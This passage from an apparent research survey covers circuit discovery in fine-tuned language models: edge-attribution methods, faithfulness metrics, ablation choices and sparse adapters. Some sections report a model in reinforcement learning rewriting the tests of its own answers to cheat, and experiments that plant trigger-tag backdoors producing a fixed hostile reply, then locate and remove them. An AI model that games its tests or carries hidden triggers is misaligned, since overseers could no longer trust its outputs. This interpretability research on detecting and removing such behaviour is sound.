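In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. In every case they found more than one circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could also have several interpretations. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so we don't know how many would pass the usual tests.

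Using more prompts will reduce sampling error, but it can't single out one circuit when several are equally good. In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard values from the bootstrap sometimes formed separate clusters, as they would if the search switched between a few valid circuits. According to the 2026 study, a few edges close to the cutoff could produce the same pattern.

### Better estimates of each edge

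Part of the noise comes from how EAP-IG estimates effects. Averaging the slope is exact when the activation moves in a straight line between its two values. The common version of EAP-IG moves the model's input in a straight line instead, so that one series of runs can score every edge. Activations inside the model then change a lot in some steps and hardly at all in others.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct for this with a method called CEAP. If the input moves from the altered prompt to the normal one in K steps, aₖ is the activation after k steps and gₖ is the gradient there, the two scores are

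EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1})/K

CEAP: g₀ · (a₁ − a₀) + g₁ · (a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1} · (a_K − a_{K−1}).

CEAP uses conductance, which multiplies each gradient by the activation's change in that step. In an example adapted from the CEAP paper's proof, one activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. It therefore contributes 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 to the output, which is the score CEAP gives it. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. A second activation rises by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so it contributes 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation above the second, although the second contributes more.

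Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks contributions correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate branches. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers process it further, so the proof doesn't extend to a whole language model.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four sets of 1,000, mapped a circuit for each set and compared all six pairs of circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across prompt sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they were not consistently more faithful. CEAP can't remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found when they measured effects exactly.

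### Different sentences, different circuits

Some of what looks like noise is a real difference in how the model handles different sentences. Wu and colleagues mapped a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts, which were written in many templates (sentence patterns). The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. A circuit mapped from a single prompt is bound to be noisy, but noise would also have reduced the overlap within groups.

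Méloux and colleagues found fairly stable circuits after paraphrasing, with an average index of 0.799. Their finding does not directly conflict with the verb-agreement result, because they mapped whole datasets and did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. A paraphrase might also stay within one group of templates.

Wu and colleagues also tested two prompts with each other's circuits. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent", the start of a phrase such as "the teachers the parent likes". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164, giving an index of 0.126. On the second prompt, the probability of the right verb forms exceeded that of the wrong ones by 0.12 in the full model and by 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit. With the first prompt's circuit, the difference was −0.22, so the model favoured the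 wrong forms. The reverse swap worked much better. On the first prompt, the second prompt's circuit gave a difference of 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model. This is a single pair, but it shows that a circuit can be faithful on one sentence and favour the wrong verb forms on another.

Sparse training forces most of a model's weights to zero, which produces smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues tested whether it also merges the circuits for different templates, using two tasks in models trained to write code, and found no consistent improvement. Circuits from different templates had an average index of 0.21 to 0.45 in the sparse models and 0.37 to 0.42 in the ordinary ones.

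Template effects are a particular problem for studies of fine-tuning because fine-tuning often changes the prompt format along with the weights. A base model usually gets plain text, while a chat model gets the same question inside a fixed format that marks the user's turn and the start of the answer. If a researcher maps each model's circuit only in its own format, a difference between the circuits could come entirely from the format. Mapping both models in both formats would separate the effect of the format from that of the weights, although the base model may have had little training on the chat format.

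Changing the mix of prompt templates can also change the measured circuit, even if the model stays the same. Suppose edge P scores 10 on one template and 0 on another, while edge Q scores 0 and 10. If 80% of the prompts use the first template, P averages 8 and Q averages 2, so a cutoff of 5 keeps only P. If 80% use the second template, the cutoff keeps only Q.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can express a task in endlessly many ways. Mapping each template separately can support the narrower claim that fine-tuning changed the circuit for the tested sentences and format, but it provides little evidence about other sentences.

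### When the base model lacks the behaviour

Faithfulness causes trouble of its own when fine-tuning adds a behaviour. Let Q be the change in some measure of the behaviour, such as the preference for the right answer, when the altered prompt becomes the normal one. Researchers usually calculate

faithfulness = Q of the circuit / Q of the full model.

Suppose the full fine-tuned model has a Q of 4.0 and its circuit has a Q of 3.6. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.9, which most people would call good. The base model can hardly do the task, so its Q is 0.1, and its circuit's Q is 0.3.

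| Model | Q of the full model | Q of the circuit | Faithfulness | Absolute gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Base | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The base circuit is closer to its model than the fine-tuned circuit is, even though its faithfulness of 3 looks like a serious failure. If the base model's Q were −0.1, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of −3, and if Q were 0, faithfulness would be undefined. A researcher who extracts circuits until each reaches a faithfulness of 0.9 may therefore fit noise in the base model and then treat the result as the mechanism that fine-tuning changed.

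The same thing happens on individual prompts within one model. Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the ratio from 1. On one verb-agreement prompt, it was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. Extreme values mostly occurred on prompts where the full model's Q was close to zero, while the absolute gap tended to be larger on prompts with a larger Q. They conclude that extreme unfaithfulness on single prompts is largely benign, because the circuit's output is not far from the model's.

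They therefore recommend adding up Q over all prompts before dividing. If the two rows of the table were two prompts for one model, the average of the ratios would be 1.95, while the ratio of the totals would be 3.9/4.1, or 0.95. The total gives little weight to prompts on which the model barely shows the behaviour. This works if such prompts are a minority. If the base model barely shows the behaviour on any prompt, the ratio is still unreliable, and the absolute gap is the safer measure.

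Small denominators don't explain every poor score. If a model has a Q of 4 on each of two prompts and a circuit has 6 on one and 2 on the other, the circuit matches the model's average exactly but is off by half on each prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the John-and-Mary circuit matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. Small denominators could well explain the scores in the tens of thousands of percent. But the middle half of the scores was also widely spread, so unusual prompts don't explain all of the variation.

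Wu and colleagues also found that the most important edges contribute much more on prompts where a behaviour is strong than on prompts where it is weak, while minor edges contribute only a little more. This makes the behaviour look more localised when it is strong. Suppose one edge contributes 0.2 to a weak behaviour and eight others contribute 0.05 each. The main edge accounts for a third of the total of 0.6. If its contribution rises to 3.6 and the others stay the same, it accounts for 90% of 4.0. If base and fine-tuned models differ in the same way, the behaviour will seem distributed before training and localised afterwards, even though the minor edges have barely changed. Wu and colleagues compared prompts within one model, so applying their finding to fine-tuning is an extrapolation.

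### Larger scores from the same connections

The strength of a behaviour, Q, also affects raw edge scores. For any set of edges that separates the model's input from its output, the conductance scores add up to Q. When Q rises, the total of these scores must rise too, even if each edge contributes the same share as before.

Sharper output probabilities can cause this without any change earlier in the model. Suppose a base model has only two possible answers, and altering the prompt moves the difference between their probabilities from 0.2 to −0.2, a change of 0.4. Suppose also that fine-tuning changes nothing except the final scores that the model converts to probabilities, which it multiplies by four. The model becomes more confident, and the same prompt change now moves the difference from 0.67 to −0.67, a change of 1.34. The edge scores across any cut therefore add up to more than three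 times as much as before.

This would add edges to any circuit with a fixed cutoff. It would also increase the distance measure that Chen and colleagues used, unless their scaling removed the difference in confidence. Dividing each score by Q would help in this example, but it brings back the small-denominator problem when the base model lacks the behaviour.

A single gradient can wrongly make a circuit look weaker after fine-tuning. With two possible answers, the slope of the right answer's probability p with respect to the logit difference is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only about 0.02 when p is 0.98. Basic edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses the gradient on the normal prompt, might therefore give the same edges lower scores once the model has become confident. Whether training seems to strengthen or weaken a circuit can depend on which estimate the researcher used.

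### What the ablation leaves in place

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the test replaces activations outside the circuit. The original test of the John-and-Mary circuit replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages that took account of token positions, and gave a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues repeated it with small variations. Replacing the activations on single edges instead of whole outputs gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Replacing activations at every position gave lower scores. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages also lowered scores, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

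The researchers also looked at a tiny transformer whose weights came from a program, so the right circuit should have been known. The model calculates the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information, so the edge must be in the circuit, but patching in its value from another input changes nothing, so by that test the edge can be left out. Three automatic methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly when the researchers defined it with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

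Mean ablation and patching from other prompts both preserve whatever is constant across the dataset. They could therefore miss the most important change from fine-tuning, such as the constant shift that Gröger and colleagues found in many adapters. If a model has learned to always answer in French, activations patched in from another prompt also contain the French shift. The components that produce the shift would seem unimportant, and a circuit without them could still look faithful. Patching from the base model would remove the shift, so this error comes from the choice of ablation.

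### Formal tests and proofs

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces informal judgements about faithfulness with three statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The independence test checks whether the performance of the rest of the model is statistically independent of the full model's performance, as it should be if the circuit contains everything relevant. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each edge in the circuit with the effect of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

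Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two that researchers had built into small models passed all three tests. Of the four discovered circuits, one that continues repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one that completes Python documentation passed only minimality. The John-and-Mary and later-year circuits, two standard examples in this field, passed none. The researchers still found the discovered circuits far better than random ones, and two of the discovered circuits could lose 20% of their edges with little effect.

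These tests would help show whether two circuits are good enough to compare, but they need care when the base model lacks the behaviour. If the model and the circuit both score close to zero and their errors are random, each may beat the other half the time. The circuit would then pass the equivalence test without reproducing any behaviour.

A proof can give a stronger guarantee than a test on sampled prompts. Hadad and colleagues gave a network and a copy of its circuit the same input, and used software to prove that their outputs never differed by more than a set amount for any input in a continuous region.

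The experiments used four small image-recognition networks. Depending on the network, only 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits found by checking sampled inputs held up throughout the surrounding region. Circuits found with proofs always did, and were only slightly larger. For one set of images, the average size rose from 16.5 to 19.2 filters (the components of these networks), but the average time per circuit rose from 0.23 seconds to about 50 minutes. Current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models.

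Hadad and colleagues also proved circuits reliable across a whole range of replacement activations, which addresses part of the problem that Miller and colleagues raised. Such proofs could rule out circuits that match a model only by luck on a few inputs, but more than one circuit could still match the model. In the XOR example, A alone and B with D both match the network on every input, so a researcher could have a proof for each circuit and still mistake the difference between them for an effect of fine-tuning.

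## Adapters whose circuit is sparse or known in advance

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Researchers therefore test their circuit-search methods on models they have built to have a known circuit, so that they can check the results against it.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 86 such models. For a typical one, a compiler turns a short program into transformer weights. A second transformer then learns to do the same computation in the same places, with weights closer to those of a conventionally trained model. On this collection, EAP-IG identified the true circuits about as well as ACDC, an older search that patches edges one at a time.

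These models start from a program, so they can't be used to test how well a search finds something that fine-tuning has added to a language model. To create such a test with a known answer, Masiak and colleagues forced a behaviour into units they had chosen in TopKLoRA, their adapter with well-defined units.

### A few units at a time

An ordinary adapter of rank 64 uses all 64 of its units on every token. TopKLoRA has the same two matrices, but only the k most active units contribute. For an input x, the adapter adds

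(α/r) B · TopKₖ(ReLU(Ax)),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and TopK keeps the k largest of the rest. Suppose Ax is (3, −1, 0.5, 2) and k is 2. ReLU gives (3, 0, 0.5, 2), TopK keeps (3, 0, 0, 2), and the adapter adds 3b₁ + 2b₄, scaled by α/r, where b₁ and b₄ are columns of B. The next token might use b₂ and b₃ instead. Each unit therefore consists of a condition on the input and a vector that the adapter adds when the condition holds strongly enough.

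TopKLoRA units learn only from the fine-tuning task. Each unit is part of the update itself, whereas an SAE feature describes activations that the model already produces. One practical drawback is that the trained adapter cannot be merged into the frozen weights, because the selection step is nonlinear.

### Finding and verifying a circuit

Masiak and colleagues trained adapters to follow instructions and to give one fixed, hostile reply whenever the prompt contained a trigger tag. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary examples and 500 with the trigger. Every trained model gave the fixed reply to at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and to at most 0.5% of those without it.

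Their search first estimates how much each unit contributes to the fixed reply, using integrated gradients on pairs of prompts with and without the trigger. Starting with the weakest, it permanently removes each unit unless doing so makes the remaining set fail the necessity or sufficiency test on 80 prompts. They use the resulting ranking to test the top 50 units, then the top 100, and so on (the steps depend on the adapter), on 1,000 other prompts. The first set to pass both tests is the verified circuit.

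Removing the set must reduce the rate of the fixed reply to exactly zero, and keeping only the set must preserve that rate to within two standard errors. When the experimenters zero a unit, no other unit takes its place among the top k. The second requirement, which tests sufficiency, is strict. By the usual formula for a paired difference, a set that loses the reply on three of the 1,000 prompts and gains it on none would pass, but one that loses it on five would fail.

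The necessity test is also strict, but it can miss rare failures. If a model still gave the reply on one prompt in 2,000 after a set was removed, that set would pass about 61% of the time. Masiak and colleagues therefore removed each verified circuit again on 4,000 further prompts, and no model gave the reply more than three times. Some of those cases may have been ordinary answers containing the same phrase, since one prompt asked for a humorous ending to a complaint about hating chores.

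### Sparse and ordinary adapters compared

Masiak and colleagues trained TopKLoRA and ordinary LoRA adapters for gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same rank, data and adapted layers, using five random seeds for each. The table gives medians. "Random set" is the share of triggered prompts that still got the fixed reply after they removed a random set as large as the circuit.

| Model and adapted layers | Circuit size, LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Random set, LoRA | Random set, TopKLoRA | Retention, LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
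|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

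The sparse adapter, TopKLoRA, had a smaller circuit than ordinary LoRA in all 30 matched pairs. In the nine-layer Gemma models, the median circuit had 300 of 4,032 units for TopKLoRA and 2,800 for ordinary LoRA. These are upper limits, because the search tested circuits of 200 and 300 units but no sizes in between.

The necessity test singled out the circuit in the sparse adapter but not in the ordinary one. Removing 300 random units from the sparse adapter left the trigger working, so the effect of removing the circuit's 300 units was specific to those units. Removing 2,800 random units from the ordinary adapter stopped the fixed reply just as well as removing the circuit did. A set that covers two-thirds of an adapter is likely to include something essential even when it is chosen at random.

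Retention measures what removing the circuit does to instruction-following. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and

retention = (score after removal − base score) / (score before removal − base score).

On one set of prompts, the nine-layer sparse Gemma models averaged 3.15 before the circuit was removed and 3.06 afterwards, while the base model scored 1.02. The models therefore retained 0.96 of their gain over the base model (2.04/2.13). Models trained without any trigger examples scored 3.14, so removing the circuit left a model close to one that had never learned the trigger.

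High retention does not show that the mechanism was localised. With adapters on every layer of Qwen, the ordinary LoRA circuit made up more than half of the adapter and was no more specific than a random set, yet removing it did no measurable harm to instruction-following. That skill was probably redundant enough across the layers to survive. With only one adapted layer, removing even the sparse circuits in these two models usually removed most of the skill.

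Stopping the reply also took far fewer units than reproducing it, as one would expect if many units work in a chain. Removing the top 1.2% to 6.8% of a sparse adapter's units was enough to bring the reply to zero, compared with 20.6% to 38.9% for ordinary adapters.

### How much of the gap comes from the units

Unlike the other adapters in the comparison, the ordinary adapters have units that are arbitrary coordinates, so a trigger signal that runs along a single direction could be a mixture of all 64 units. The 69.4% may therefore exaggerate how widely ordinary LoRA spread the behaviour.

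In another experiment, Masiak and colleagues varied k in the nine-layer Gemma adapter while keeping the rank at 64. With k at 64, the number of active units is unlimited, but ReLU still ties the adapter to its own coordinates. The median circuit was 13.7% of the adapter, compared with 5.0% when k was 8. These runs used an earlier setup, and only two of the three models with k at 64 had a verified circuit, so the comparison with 69.4% is rough. Still, much of the reduction seems to come from ReLU rather than from limiting each token to eight units.

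ReLU also changes what the adapter can compute, so this experiment can't show whether the mechanism became more compact or only easier to describe. Limiting the number of active units did seem to reduce side effects, as retention on one set of prompts was 1.00 with k at 8 and 0.73 with k at 64.

A second possibility is that the search works better on sparse adapters. In the one-layer Gemma models, Masiak and colleagues repeated the removal step in random order, without the estimates of importance. The number of remaining units, out of 448, rose from 18 to 54 in the sparse adapters and from 165 to 211 in the ordinary ones. The ordinary adapters therefore kept about four times as many units as the sparse ones, down from about nine times.

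Searching in random orders also produced different circuits. In the sparse adapters, the surviving sets had a median Jaccard index of only 0.14 with the original ones, though this was above the 0.03 expected by chance, and they shared a core of three to nine units. The final verified circuits grew from 22% to 61% of the adapter and still passed both tests. The size of a verified circuit therefore depends on the search as well as on the model.

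### Planting a circuit

Masiak and colleagues trained a behaviour into chosen units using gradient routing, a method introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) in *Gradient Routing*. The model processes every example normally, but during the backward pass a mask controls which parts of the network the example can change. If an example would shift two units by 0.3 and 0.5, a mask of (1, 0) lets the first shift by 0.3 and keeps the second unchanged.

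Cloud and colleagues found that this can also collect related material that nobody labelled. They trained a language model so that learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one coordinate of the residual stream in the chosen layers. Afterwards, that coordinate was also associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". Shilov, Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using a version that masks the gradients of the weights themselves. Unlabelled examples of the subject they wanted to isolate still mainly changed the designated weights.

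Masiak and colleagues used that version. They allowed training on trigger examples to change only the first d units in each of the 63 adapted matrices across nine layers of Gemma, while training on ordinary examples could change every unit. They then ran the same search as before, without giving it the locations of the planted units.

| Units per matrix (total planted) | Median circuit size | Share of circuit inside the planted set | Expected by chance |
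|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 (504) | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 (252) | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 (126) | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 (63) | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |
| No routing, compared with the set of 504 | 200 | 11% | 12.5% |

Each row gives the median of three models, except the row for 63 planted units, where one of the three failed verification. The search finds planted units far more often than chance, and the models without routing rule out a built-in preference for the first few units of each matrix. However, the results varied a good deal. With 252 planted units, the share inside the planted set ranged from 36% to 96%.

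The planted set only partly identifies the correct circuit. Removing all of it stopped the fixed reply on all 4,000 test prompts in every model, so the reply depended on planted units. But Masiak and colleagues did not know which planted units the model would use, and a circuit could also include units that had learned only from ordinary examples. The table shows how much of each circuit lay in the planted set, but not whether the search found every planted unit that mattered.

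In the sufficiency test, keeping the whole planted set reproduced the behaviour in only 2 of 11 models, yet in all 11 some smaller subset of it passed both tests. The reply rate came close to 100% within the first 10 to 30 planted units, and adding more planted units then lowered it. Some planted units apparently suppress the reply when the rest of the adapter is off.

Masiak and colleagues conclude that several circuits can produce the behaviour, some inside the planted set and some that mix planted units with others.

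### Training decides how far a behaviour spreads

The routed models give stronger evidence that training affects how widely a behaviour spreads than the comparison with ordinary LoRA does. The models with and without routing had the same kind of units, rank and data, so arbitrary coordinates can't explain the difference. Routing with the widest planted set reduced the median circuit from 200 units to 50 and moved it to where the researchers had directed it.

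Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a less artificial behaviour in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles, where it could cheat by rewriting the test of its answer. They added two groups of neurons to every MLP block and used a monitor that caught one kind of cheating. Training on the answers it flagged could change only the second group, which they deleted afterwards.

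Before the second group was deleted, the model cheated in this way on up to 38% of puzzles. Afterwards, cheating of every kind was close to zero. When both groups were trained on every answer and the second was then deleted, the model still cheated about 22% of the time. Having a separate group for the behaviour was therefore not enough without also controlling which examples updated that group.

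*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports a parallel result in pretraining. Models trained from scratch with most of their weights at zero had circuits for simple tasks that were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. The training method, as well as the behaviour, can therefore affect how distributed a mechanism is, so a result from one kind of fine-tuning may not hold for another.

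It is less clear how far the TopKLoRA results extend. The largest model had 7 billion parameters and no ordinary LoRA version for comparison. The behaviour was one fixed reply to one tag, which is easy to count and may be unusually easy to isolate. The search also requires a known trigger, because it uses pairs of prompts with and without it, so an engineer who only suspects a backdoor could not run it.

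The circuits also include only adapter units, so their sizes don't count the frozen attention heads and MLP neurons that turn the units' output into a reply. Many such components can be involved. Jin and colleagues' adapter, for example, acts at one point but relies on many existing heads. A circuit of 300 adapter units may therefore be a compact set of sources that acts through a widely distributed set of mediators.

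### Compressing a behaviour after fine-tuning

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, tried to concentrate a behaviour that full fine-tuning had already taught. They start with the difference ΔW between the fine-tuned and base weights and learn an on/off gate for each row and column:

W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW, with Mⱼₖ = (gate of row j) × (gate of column k).

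The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of M multiplies the matching entry of ΔW. A weight therefore keeps its change only if both of its gates are on. If half the rows and half the columns of a matrix are on, a quarter of the changes remain. Training turns off as many gates as possible while keeping the task loss within a set limit, and it continues to adjust ΔW as it does so. Lin and colleagues call the remaining changes a carrier.

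The carrier is necessary by construction, because turning off every gate restores the base model exactly. The same is true of a whole LoRA adapter, so its necessity does not show that each part of the carrier matters. The useful measurement is how much of the update the training could turn off.

| Model | Always answering "I don't know" | Refusing harmful requests | Shakespearean style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
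| Qwen3-0.6B | 78.0% | 74.5% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.4% | 81.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 59.3% | 50.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | 84.4% | 29.9% |

Style was the hardest behaviour to compress in every model, and the carriers also lost part of it. In Mistral, the average style score fell from 1.75 to 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 5. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model encodes style more diffusely than the other two behaviours.

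However, all the style runs allowed the loss to rise by only 1%, while most of the others allowed 30%, and a higher limit generally gives a sparser carrier. The two Qwen runs for refusal and style both used 1%, and the difference was still large (74.5% against 41.2%). That supports their reading for one small model.

They also tried to switch the behaviours off without changing the weights, by placing 20 learned vectors before the prompt. In all six comparisons, this brought models with a carrier closer to the base model than it brought ordinary fine-tuned models. Some of that closeness may predate the vectors, because compressing Mistral's refusal update had already raised its score on a general-knowledge test from 50.1% to 57.0%, near the base model's 59.8%. Knowing where the carrier was did not clearly help. Training the vectors to reset the carrier's activations as well as the output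 worked better than targeting the output alone in two of the six cases, equally well in one and worse in three.

Lin and colleagues also trained only the gates for refusal in the DeepSeek model, leaving ΔW as fine-tuning had produced it. They could then turn off only 28% to 34% of the update, compared with 81% when the weights could adjust. The model still refused 98% to 99% of harmful requests when the loss budget stopped the compression, so refusal might have survived with less of the update. Even so, most of the compression depended on further training that reorganised the update. The compact carrier shows that the behaviour can be more localised, but not that the original fine-tuning had stored it in that carrier.

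## A test that could separate localised from distributed change

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a fine-tuned behaviour depends on a few components or on many. The procedure below combines published advice on patching with controls from separate studies. None of the studies it draws on ran every part.

1. Choose the behaviour, the score, the units and the cutoffs for "few" and "most", and divide the prompts into three sets.
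2. Fine-tune several copies of the base model with different random seeds, and several control copies on similar data without the behaviour.
3. Rank the units with gradients on the first set of prompts.
4. On the second set, swap the weights of the top-ranked units between the base and fine-tuned models, in both directions and in groups of increasing size.
5. On the third set, repeat the swaps for one chosen group and for matched random groups.
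6. Map a circuit in every copy, and test whether training for the behaviour changed the circuit more than the control training did.

Steps 4 and 5 move weights, so they look for sources. Swapping activations afterwards would show which components act as mediators.

### What to decide in advance

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for candidate components, from confirmatory patching, which checks a circuit already proposed. The two need separate prompts, because a ranking of components partly reflects quirks of the prompts used to produce it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* used 50 prompts to rank heads, 10 to check them and 9 for the final test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, also keeps one test set private. For the John-and-Mary task, the private set contains names and objects absent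 from the public data.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to rank by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two answers before it converts them to probabilities. With two possible answers, the same increase of 2 in this gap could raise a probability from 0.2% to 1.5% or from 27% to 73%, depending on where the gap started. Probabilities can also hide components that work against a behaviour. Using probability, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, missed a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of the right name. The altered prompt had already reduced that name's probability to 0.03, so the head could hardly lower it further. The same problem arises when an experimenter moves weights into a base model that almost never shows the behaviour.

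Many behaviours have no single answer token, so the misalignment study compared the average log-probability per token of a misaligned answer and an aligned one. A continuous score like this suits ranking, but the final test should measure how often the behaviour appears in answers the model writes freely, because that is what people want to change.

The choice of unit can determine the result. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, mapped a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models. The median share of a prompt's circuit that recurred in at least half of the task's prompts was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were single neurons. But the head-and-block circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another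 task's, or 5.4 points more with a different ranking method. Neuron circuits were much more specific. Someone who chose the unit after seeing these results could report either a stable circuit or a task-specific one.

The ranking method also needs to be held constant, because different methods can find different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani's two methods gave circuits of heads and blocks with a Jaccard index of only 0.23 for the same task. Circuits that one of these methods, EAP-IG, found for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56.

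Several seeds are necessary because the same behaviour might arise elsewhere in the model in a second training run. The control copies should be trained on data with the same prompt format, subject and answer length, but without the behaviour. In the misalignment study, the control was a model trained on harmless medical advice. Restoring the medical model's five selected heads in this control barely changed its preference score, from −0.151 to −0.147.

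Researchers can also use weights from the control copies as replacements. If putting base weights into five heads removes the behaviour but putting control weights there does not, those heads probably carry something the model learns in both kinds of training, such as the answer format.

### Ranking the units, then swapping them

Gradients can rank thousands of units quickly, but Sun and colleagues' comparison of approximate and exact weight patching shows that the top-ranked units need checking. MIB supports using gradients for this first step. Mueller and colleagues kept circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of a model upwards, plotted faithfulness against size, and measured the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is the best score. Random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75 on 11 combinations of model and task, while the common version of EAP-IG scored 0.00 to 0.22.

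Patching every edge exactly did not always work better. It scored 0.02 on the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for this slow method. They also note that it tests each edge alone and may not predict the effect of changing several together.

Later entries to the benchmark suggest two ways to improve the ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign. Together with other changes to edge selection, this slightly improved on EAP-IG for the John-and-Mary task in the two smallest models, but it did much worse on one multiple-choice task (0.45 against 0.14). Another team averaged the scores from four methods, and in all three cases it tested, its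 circuits favoured the right answer more strongly than EAP-IG's did. MIB mostly uses tasks that its models already do well, so these results don't show how reliable the rankings are in a base model that lacks the behaviour.

The choice of replacement values affects how localised a mechanism looks. Zhang and Nanda altered factual prompts for GPT-2 XL by adding random noise to the subject or by substituting another subject. When they restored groups of MLP blocks, the peak in the early-to-middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with substitution. They suspect that noise pushes the model outside its normal range, and they recommend substitution where possible. In a study of fine-tuning, base weights are the natural replacement, though the resulting hybrid model can still behave abnormally.

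The test must also measure groups of components directly, because adding up their separate effects can underestimate their joint effect. When Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP blocks together, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects, respectively. They recommend starting with single layers and treating the result for a window of several layers as the joint effect of all of them.

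Let b₀ be the behaviour score of the base model and b₁ that of the fine-tuned model. For a group of units S,

R(S) = (b₁ − score of the fine-tuned model with S restored) / (b₁ − b₀)

T(S) = (score of the base model with S transplanted − b₀) / (b₁ − b₀).

Both are 0 for an empty group and 1 for a group that includes every changed weight. Plotting them against group size avoids having to choose one circuit size and shows the different trade-offs. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

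Both curves rise steeply if the behaviour is localised and slowly if it comes from many small effects adding up. T can rise long before R if units are redundant, while R rises first if they must work together.

The two curves come from the same underlying measurements. Restoring S leaves exactly the model one would get by transplanting everything except S, so

R(S) = 1 − T(everything except S).

This holds for weight swaps, provided the units cover all the changed weights. It does not generally hold for activation swaps.

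### Fair random groups

A random group should match the chosen one in every respect that could make removing it more damaging. Li and Subramani matched their controls by number and type of unit. MLP blocks were about 4% of the units in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit, so an unmatched random group would have contained mostly attention heads. The misalignment study matched its random heads by layer.

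The random units should also match the chosen ones in how much fine-tuning changed their weights, because restoring a head's original weights can have a larger effect if those weights changed a lot. An experimenter can measure this by squaring the change in each of a unit's weights, adding up the squares and taking the square root, then draw random units with a similar total change from the same layers. If the chosen heads changed far more than any others in their layers, no fair match exists, and the comparison can't separate the importance of those heads from the size of their update.

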